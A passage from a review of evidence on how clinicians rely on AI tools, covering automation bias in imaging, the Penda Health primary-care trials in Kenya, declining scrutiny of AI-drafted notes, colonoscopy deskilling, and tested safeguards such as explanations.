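Some errors are obvious. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested software for detecting bleeding in the head on 3,902 scans, and describes certain false alarms as often easy for readers to dismiss. A language model's mistakes may be harder to spot because they can come with a fluent argument. In a chest imaging study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, the quality of the model's reasoning led readers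 to accept correct advice, but may also have led them to accept wrong suggestions.

### False alarms and misses

Evidence from image reading does not consistently show that an AI's misses are harder for clinicians to catch than its false alarms. In theory they should be, because only a false alarm gives the clinician something to examine.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot on lung cancer, measured both types of error. The 2026 mammography experiment also measured both, as did *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, which used stored images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examined false alarms about aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries).

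| Task | When the AI missed an abnormality | When the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | Readers' misses rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0% | Readers' false alarms rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0% |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% | Specificity rose from 21% to 39% |
| Fetal abnormalities on stored ultrasound images | Readers followed the AI in 70% of cases | Readers followed the AI in 76% of cases |
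| Brain aneurysms on MRI scans | Not reported | Inexperienced readers called 23% of cases normal instead of 63%; very experienced readers did not change |

In the lung cancer pilot, readers gave up roughly 60% to 71% of their correct answers after a false alarm, compared with 18% to 31% after a miss. They had already been suspicious of about half the healthy images, so it may not have taken much for a false alarm to change their answers.

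The mammography results suggest the opposite, but automation bias alone can't easily explain them. With AI, readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancer it had missed, but also fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged. A false warning can hardly have persuaded readers that a woman was healthy. Using AI may have made them more reluctant to recall anyone, perhaps because they expected it to point out the cancers. That reluctance could also explain some of the fall in sensitivity. The eye-tracking differences were also small. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on points in the images 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, according to AuntMinnie.

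In the fetal ultrasound figures, readers appear to have followed both types of AI error at similar rates, but the figures don't show how often they would have made the same mistakes unaided. The paper also reports that readers rejected 30% of the false alarms, which can't be right if they followed 76% of them.

Clinicians can catch findings that an AI misses. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 study of children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions. They were right on 76 of these, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. This count excludes AI errors that most radiologists accepted, so it cannot be used to calculate an over-reliance rate.

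Radiologists may even be more critical of AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers who received a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found.

Recent evidence on alerts is mainly about false alarms. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, only 19% agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with their reading, but only 3% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If they behave as they say, they will often reject correct warnings about bleeding they have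 overlooked, which are the alerts that could help most. The survey did not measure what they did when an alert fired or when the AI missed a bleed.

A manufacturer can change the software's threshold to reduce one type of error, but this increases the other. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the mammography work, recommends considering the harm from misses when setting the threshold. The threshold matters even more in triage. The researcher Bernstein pointed out in an interview with AJMC (2026) that it can determine which images no radiologist reads.

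### Learning from outcomes

Clinicians often don't find out what happens to their patients. For example, a patient with a missed fracture may go to another hospital. Seeing these outcomes might help clinicians learn when to distrust a device. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn this if they saw every outcome immediately.

In two experiments, 223 physicians decided whether to give an unproven drug to 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups. In the second experiment, the drug also had no effect on recovery.

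| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 51.0 | 47.2 |
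| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians treated more of the patients the AI favoured and thought the drug worked better in them. After seeing all 60 patients in the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, above the midpoint. Physicians who rated it higher did not follow its classification significantly more often. Vinas and colleagues did not ask about reliability in the second experiment.

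The physicians' decisions may have hidden the error in the first experiment. Because they gave the drug more often to "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" group. The classification would have seemed correct to anyone who did not look at treated and untreated patients separately. This cannot explain the results of the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did.

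In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have judged the drug by that figure and paid too little attention to patients who recovered without it. That would explain why they overrated the drug, but not why they rated it differently in the two groups.

It is unclear how much of the effect came from AI, because neither experiment included a group that received the same classification from a human expert or a group that received no classification. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, internet volunteers showed the same pattern without an explicitly AI-based classification. Physicians treating a real disease would have other knowledge to draw on. Even so, a hospital should not assume that staff will detect a faulty classification just by seeing how patients fare.

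### When the clinician also produces the input

In ultrasound, the clinician captures the image that the AI analyses, so a poor image can cause both to make errors. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) asked 20 medical students and doctors to scan the same five patients. Each patient had a thyroid nodule, a lump in the thyroid gland, and one nodule was cancerous. Participants graded each nodule's risk, chose their best image for the software to analyse, and then graded the nodule again. The researchers inferred from the grades and measurements whether each participant was recommending a biopsy.

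Operators' recommendations were right in 69.8% of cases before AI and 69.2% after. Operators changed their recommendation in 11 of 90 cases, four times from wrong to right and seven times from right to wrong. The software's accuracy averaged 71.3% but ranged from 40% to 100% between operators, though they all scanned the same patients with the same equipment. The software recognised the cancer in only 15% of scans.

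The software gave different answers about the same nodule, so its answer depended on the image it received. But the study does not show that some operators consistently supply better images. Each operator scanned only five patients, so 40% means two right answers and 100% means five. If all 20 operators had been equally likely to get a right answer for each patient, one or two would probably have scored 100% by luck and about one would have scored 40%. Experts rated the senior doctors' scanning much more highly than the students', yet the software was no more accurate for the senior doctors (72%) than for the students (74%).

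The software's task also differed from the operators'. The software classified a nodule as possibly benign or possibly malignant, while the operator had to decide whether its appearance and size justified a biopsy. Three of the five patients had benign nodules that experts would still have biopsied. An operator who accepted a correct "possibly benign" for these patients and recommended against a biopsy would have made the wrong recommendation. Counting how often clinicians accept correct output would record this error as appropriate reliance.

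Studies of stored images cannot show how an operator's choice of image affects the AI, because every reader and the AI receive the same images. Earlier studies in which this software helped junior doctors used images that experienced operators had taken and selected. Stored images can also make the AI seem more independent of the operator than it is. During a live scan, an operator who overlooks the suspicious edge of a nodule may choose an image that leaves it out, and the AI may then appear to confirm the operator's mistake.

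Other devices also depend on what the user supplies. Li and Wang describe software for thyroid cell samples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.978 on scanner images of 100 slides but 0.895 on smartphone images of the same slides. In the simulated consultations, the assistant had only the conversation to work from, so it could not consider a symptom the doctor had never asked about.

### Checking a drafted note

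A doctor who checks an AI-drafted note mostly compares it with a conversation they took part in. If the draft lists warfarin among the patient's medicines, the doctor can recall whether it came up, look it up or ask the patient. A doctor who relies too much on the draft can therefore sign a false statement that would have taken seconds to correct. Omissions are still a problem, since a missing allergy is harder to notice than an invented one. A suggested diagnosis is harder to check than a note, because confirming that a shadow on a scan is benign may require a biopsy.

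Many draft notes contain both a record of what the patient said, such as "chest pain since Tuesday", and a diagnosis, such as "probably muscular". A doctor might check the record carefully but accept the diagnosis too easily, and a single error count for the whole note would not show the difference.

Existing studies provide little information about either habit. Most of the administrative and documentation studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed assessed whether staff found the tool useful and acceptable. A few measured the quality of the output, which does not show how many errors reviewers missed. Doctors' checking may also get worse in routine use, when they have many notes to sign and little time.

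### Which findings apply to other tasks

Wrong output tends to make clinicians' decisions worse. This is the most widely applicable finding, and it has appeared in studies of X-rays, mammograms and photographs of eardrums, so a manufacturer should expect it with a new device unless testing shows otherwise. The manufacturer cannot assume the effect will be the same size, because it varied greatly even among the imaging studies. In the aneurysm study, very experienced readers showed no change after false alarms.

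Some lessons about measurement also apply to other tasks. Researchers need to report false alarms and misses separately because clinicians can respond to them differently. They also need to test a device with live input if its users will supply that input.

Most other findings cannot yet be transferred from one task to another because the tasks differed in too many ways. Radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues usually made errors when the AI did, while intensive care doctors usually stopped unsafe doses. But the radiologists were judging subtle features with the AI's suggestion already on the screen, whereas the doctors had chosen their own doses before they saw extreme suggestions. Either difference could explain the results, as could the clinicians' training or what the researchers had told them about the AI.

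Jackson and colleagues suggest that reading images may depend more on visual search, while diagnosing from symptoms may depend more on forming and testing hypotheses. A warning that makes a radiologist look at the right part of a scan might not help a doctor who has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. Results can differ even between two classification tasks. Küper and colleagues report that their findings on dermatologists differed significantly from those from an earlier experiment in which non-experts matched pictures to periods of art.

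To find out which property matters, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by showing the same radiologists the same scans with different rates of AI error. Until they do, a hospital that knows how its radiologists respond to chest X-ray software has little basis for predicting how they will respond to a stroke alert.

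## Working conditions and long-term use

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians judged a few dozen cases in one or two sittings, with no patient waiting for the result. At work they face queues, interruptions and possible lawsuits, and they may use the same device for years. Researchers have begun to study these conditions, but mostly one at a time and only over weeks or months.

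### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure in their experiment on estimating the share of tumour cells with and without AI. The 28 participants, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, judged 20 images in each round, with a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference answer, because one common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

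Automation bias was recorded when a participant who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI output. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers abandoned after wrong output | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
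| Average error in those 19 estimates, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average movement towards the AI's estimate (0 = none, 1 = all the way) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the true rate could have been about four percentage points higher or lower under time pressure. The larger errors under the countdown also come from those few cases, so they could be due to chance. The best-supported finding is that participants moved further towards the AI's estimate when hurried (p = 0.017).

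Participants may have had good reason to move further towards the AI's estimates, because the countdown made their unaided estimates worse. But they also moved towards the AI's inaccurate estimates, though less than towards its accurate ones.

The 7% figure probably understates the danger from wrong output, because in many of the 560 estimates the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Right output led participants to correct 29 wrong answers, fewer than the 38 right answers they abandoned after wrong output. The AI reduced the average error in percentage points but did slightly more harm than good at the 25% threshold, at least among the answers that changed to match it.

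Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. A pathologist with 60 slides left can hurry through the easy ones and spend five minutes on a hard one, which the experiment did not allow. Earlier research on automation outside medicine is also inconsistent. Some experiments found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, while others found that they relied on it less.

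### Workload

Hospitals often buy AI to reduce workload, which could also relieve time pressure. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a review with a meta-analysis, covers 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. The studies measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires. Thirteen tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and the meta-analysis pooled results only for this type of software.

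Clinicians' odds of burnout were about half as high after they started using the software (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). They also reported less effort and felt less rushed. However, each pooled result came from only two or three studies, and most participants were volunteers who adopted the software early. The prediction interval for burnout ran from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout could fall sharply or rise in the next hospital to introduce the software.

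Results for other kinds of AI were mixed. In a children's emergency department, average workload scores rose from 43 to 57 out of 100 after staff began receiving sepsis alerts. Radiologists who used AI to read prostate MRI scans reported no significant change in workload, but their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. In a simulation of major bleeding, doctors and nurses found transfusion decisions slightly less demanding with software (57.1) than with paper instructions (64.5).

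None of the 21 studies used an established measure of automation bias or of the effort clinicians spend checking output. Without one, changes in workload scores are hard to interpret. Doctors could report less effort because the drafts they receive are accurate or because they sign every draft after a glance. Sepsis alerts might increase workload because staff investigate them properly or because most are false alarms.

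Workload can also be measured by the number of cases people have to read, and the evidence from ordinary care is much stronger on that measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the number of readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76).

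The MASAI trial shows that radiologists in a screening programme can use AI to do far less reading without missing more cancers. Its main results do not show how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong, or how tired they were. If a hospital uses the time saved to give each radiologist more mammograms, the time pressure may return.

### Liability

Fear of a lawsuit can change how clinicians use a device even if its accuracy stays the same. A radiologist who overrules an AI warning and turns out to be wrong leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury. To avoid that risk, the radiologist might recall a woman for more tests despite thinking her mammogram looks normal. Researchers would count this as over-reliance, although the radiologist never believed the warning.

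In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors considered a negligence claim against a radiologist who had used AI. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI output available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, before and after seeing the output. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

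Jurors' attitudes could therefore encourage radiologists to read a scan before seeing the AI output, which is also a possible safeguard against over-reliance. But the extra reading takes time, and a hospital that bought the software to speed up reporting may not allow for it. The extra reading also gives only partial legal protection, since more than half of the jurors still found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

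The experiment measured jurors' opinions, so it does not show how radiologists would behave. A radiologist worried about liability might read each scan carefully twice, or only glance at it the first time so that the record shows two readings. To find out, researchers would need to observe radiologists at work before and after a change in liability rules or hospital policy.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

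Two large studies followed clinicians using AI with their own patients at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a health professional with three years of training who diagnoses and treats common illnesses.

Penda's software, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore the advice. Kenya's device regulator decided that the software was outside its remit, so it is not an AI medical device under Kenyan rules, but clinicians still have to decide whether to accept its advice, as they do with a device.

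*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although the two groups compared add up to 39,579. Penda gave the software to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. It also ran the software silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

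In the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the software but did little to encourage them, and many ignored it. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, discussed successful cases in teaching sessions, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

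Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. During the period of active encouragement, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. Encouragement probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during that month.

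The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it, so many errors remained despite the 13% reduction. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better documentation.

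Penda's rewards for resolving red alerts could also encourage clinicians to accept wrong advice as well as right, or to reword a note until the alert disappears. Penda found in its own checks that the red alerts were generally good, so accepting more of them probably helped on balance. The same policy would be dangerous with a less accurate device. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

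Four days after that study ended, Penda's clinics began enrolling patients in a randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the software and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Unlike in the earlier study, the clinical officers received no added incentives to use it.

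| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to use the AI | Coaching and comparison with peers, after the first month | No added incentives |
| Doctors' ratings of the records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Higher ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness with AI |
| Median visit length | 16.4 minutes with AI, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |
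| Main result for patients | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the group without AI, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

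Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28%. Under-reliance was therefore probably a bigger problem than over-reliance in these clinics. However, the totals do not show how often clinicians followed the 42 alerts that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate.

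The comparison group may also have learned from the software. If the trial assigned clinicians to groups afresh, some of those working without AI had used it until a few days earlier. Korom and colleagues had found that the share of visits in which clinicians with AI triggered a red alert on their first attempt fell gradually, from 45% at the start to 35% at the end. Any such improvement that persisted without the AI would have made the trial's two groups more alike.

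### Why better decisions may not improve outcomes

Most patients at these clinics recover regardless of what the clinician does. About 98% of those in the trial had no treatment failure within two weeks. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, an expert will mark it as an error, but the patient will almost certainly get better. The harm from unnecessary antibiotics, such as resistant bacteria, may affect other people years later.

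Even a useful reduction in errors could be too small for such a trial to detect. In the 2025 study, AI prevented a treatment error in roughly 72 of every 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have caused treatment to fail, the AI would prevent three to four failures per 1,000 patients. Reliably detecting that reduction would take about 65,000 patients, under the trial's assumptions about how much patients of the same clinician resemble each other. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a much larger benefit, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%.

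The AI may also have improved clinicians' notes more than their treatment of patients. Clinicians in the trial could copy its suggestions into their notes, which would raise the ratings even if the patient received the same care. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients in the AI group and 79% of those in the other group, and the two groups used antibiotics correctly about equally often. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained a habit for the AI to change. The AI also made little difference to how often clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure.

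Some decisions take much longer than two weeks to affect health. For example, starting treatment for high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later. The patient also has to buy the medicine and keep taking it, and AI advice to the clinician does not lower the price.

Patients' reports can also be a poor measure of treatment quality. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had received the medicine they needed. A clinician who correctly refuses an antibiotic may therefore seem to have a worse result, because the patient goes to another clinic to get one.

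The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but it does not show that the better-rated decisions were worthless. It also cannot rule out rare harms. The researchers cite calculations suggesting that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

### Whether clinicians keep checking

Both Kenyan studies lasted about 12 weeks. Over a longer period, clinicians might check a reliable device less and less. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, looked at this possibility in its AI Airlock programme while testing how current rules apply to AI products. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products that the programme examined between April 2025 and March 2026.

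One of its main conclusions is that human oversight can vary over a device's life. A manufacturer might state that a doctor will check every output and treat this as a permanent protection against errors. If the doctor checks carefully in January but barely looks by December, the protection has weakened even though the software has not changed.

The MHRA's main example is TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts notes. In real-world testing it had a precision of 0.989. Precision is the share of the software's output that is correct, so about 11 in every 1,000 items were wrong. If each note contained 30 items and errors were scattered at random, more than a quarter of notes would contain at least one error. Precision also doesn't measure how often the software leaves out something it should have recorded.

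In a hypothetical example, the software makes 11 errors per 1,000 items, and doctors at first catch 80% of them, leaving about two in the signed notes. If their checking declines and they catch only 40%, between six and seven remain. The software's precision is 0.989 in both cases, so a manufacturer that monitored only precision would not detect the decline.

The MHRA presents declining scrutiny as one of the programme's main findings, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on the software.

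| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 | Measured in real-world testing |
| About 39% of TORTUS notes went beyond the software's intended purpose without active controls, and 20% with them | Measured in real-world notes |
| Clinicians check less as they come to trust a product | Expected by workshop participants |
| Review time and the extent of edits could reveal a decline in checking | Suggested in workshops |

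The participants' expectation that doctors would check their notes less over time is plausible and fits older research on automation complacency. But the programme report gives no figures showing that this happened among doctors using TORTUS. Hospitals should monitor for this decline without assuming that it happens everywhere or at a particular speed.

Software can automatically record how long a doctor spends reviewing each note and what the doctor edits. Neither measure reliably shows how carefully the doctor checked, and both can change over time for good reasons. If an update halves the number of errors in the drafts, doctors will make fewer corrections even if they check just as carefully. A doctor may also review notes faster after learning where the software tends to make mistakes.

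A sudden fall in either signal would still be a reason to investigate. The hospital could then have an independent reviewer compare a sample of drafts with recordings of the consultations and calculate the share of draft errors that remained in the signed notes. A rise in that share over several months would be direct evidence that checking had become less effective.

Some participants also questioned what standard the software should meet. Members of the programme's expert committee suggested that automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes. Patients might therefore still have better notes than before even if clinicians checked them less, provided the remaining errors were no more serious than those clinicians used to make.

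A manufacturer might also reduce checking deliberately. Workshop participants discussed whether the maker of DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by their risk of cancer, could plan to reduce in stages how many of the device's outputs clinicians confirm. A regulator could assess such a plan, whereas a gradual decline in clinicians' attention may go unnoticed until a patient is harmed.

### Colonoscopy after using AI

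Regular use of AI might also cause deskilling, meaning that clinicians become less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected polyps on the live video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors then used it for some patients and not for others. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

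A fall of six percentage points would matter because patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the study did not include doctors who had never used AI, so another change at the same time could have caused the fall, such as a change in patients that made adenomas less likely. The doctors were also busier, and tired doctors may miss more polyps. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including 734 with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal that needs testing, as does *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary that urges caution.

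Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the software for other patients, and may have become used to waiting for its marks. Such a habit might disappear a few weeks after they stopped using AI. Patients examined without AI would be at risk in either case, but lost skill would require retraining, while a reminder might be enough to correct a habit.

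A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

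| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors' rate of 36.3% after AI may overstate any lasting improvement, because three of the seven, all with low rates at the start, did very few colonoscopies in the final phase. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of colonoscopies before AI and 38.8% after.

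The Polish result corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below both Norwegian confidence intervals. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against deskilling on that scale, but it does not rule out a smaller loss of skill.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while Pedersen and colleagues left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial in which much of the benefit of AI came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors become worse at finding the small polyps that AI usually marks for them, the measure Pedersen and colleagues used could miss the decline.

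The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group. The inexperienced doctors performed their final colonoscopies about two years, on average, after their first one in the study, and improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some deskilling. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then tested all of them without it and counted adenomas of every size, would give a firmer answer.

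It is also unclear how much the extra polyps that doctors find with AI matter to patients. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, says that long-term studies have not yet established whether finding more very small polyps prevents deaths from bowel cancer. ACCEPT, a large ongoing study, should help answer this.

### What nobody has measured over months and years

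The studies described here do not show whether the same clinicians accept more wrong output after a year with a device than in their first week. The Norwegian trial followed doctors for long enough, but it measured how many polyps they found, not how they responded to the software's mistakes. The longest studies in the workload review lasted six months and did not measure errors in checking. Automation complacency over a device's life therefore remains a prediction from short experiments and other industries.

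No long-term study has tested whether clinicians learn from AI either. Kenyan clinicians triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks went by. This may be because they became better at treating patients, or only because they became better at writing notes that did not trigger alerts. Korom and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted without the software. Seeing how patients fare may not correct bad habits, since physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues still favoured a worthless classification after seeing 60 outcomes.

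Trainees who have AI marks on the screen from their first day may never develop the skill that an experienced radiologist could lose. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so their results provide little evidence about complete beginners.

Software updates could make long-term reliance harder to predict. Suppose a radiologist learns over two years that a device often misses wrist fractures but rarely misses hip fractures. An update then makes the device better at finding wrist fractures and worse at finding hip fractures. The habits that used to protect patients would now lead the radiologist to reject correct output on wrists and miss fractures in hips. None of the studies described here measured how long clinicians take to adjust after an update.

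## Safeguards that have been tested

Researchers have tried to help clinicians catch an AI's errors by explaining its output, citing sources for it, withholding predictions likely to mislead, training clinicians, displaying confidence ratings, and asking clinicians to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Clinicians sometimes scored better on average with these safeguards. But none of the trials described here shows that a safeguard led clinicians to reject more wrong output while still accepting correct output as often. Most of the trials could not have shown this, because they lacked a suitable comparison group or reported a single score for correct and wrong output together.

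### Explanations

An explanation gives the clinician something to check besides the answer. If the software suggests pneumonia but its heat map highlights an area outside the lungs, the doctor has grounds to ignore the suggestion. If the heat map highlights a faint shadow that the doctor overlooked, the doctor may accept a correct suggestion they would otherwise have rejected.

An influential experiment from 2023 found little sign of this benefit. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose hospital patients from written cases. Their accuracy was about 73% without AI. It fell to 61.7% with an AI that made systematic errors, and adding explanations barely improved it.

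Later results are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI output alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four did better with explanations and 20 did worse. The average does not show whether the explanations helped dermatologists reject wrong output, accept right output, or both.

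Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four AI displays by asking 153 primary care doctors to diagnose 12 photographs of skin conditions each. Some doctors saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a short explanation written by a language model. The AI's diagnosis by itself raised the doctors' accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 18 points among doctors who also saw the written explanation.

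Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. On average, they did eight points worse with written explanations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better, so a manufacturer could not use this result to choose between the two displays.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors resisted wrong output, because it hardly changed their accuracy with any of the four displays. But the task was so hard that the doctors' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. If a doctor switched from one wrong diagnosis to another suggested by the AI, their measured accuracy would not change. The earlier experiments on mammograms and eardrums, where unaided readers were right more often, give a better idea of how much harm wrong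 output can do.

Written explanations may also have helped doctors judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who realizes they may be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, though the experiment allowed neither.

The researchers gave 623 people without medical training an easier task, telling melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and by 8.6 points with the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 points without it. For these volunteers, a fluent explanation seems to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

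### Visible steps and cited sources

Some newer systems show the evidence they used as well as their reasoning. An agentic AI chooses and uses tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it works on a question, and can display the result of each step. In principle, a doctor can then check the guideline or the calculation directly.

Yan and colleagues, whose ranking exercise with three physicians was described earlier, compared an agentic AI with the same model without its tools. The version without tools, which they call reasoning AI, still wrote out its reasoning. The agentic AI was right in 35% of the 315 cases, and the reasoning AI in about 22%.

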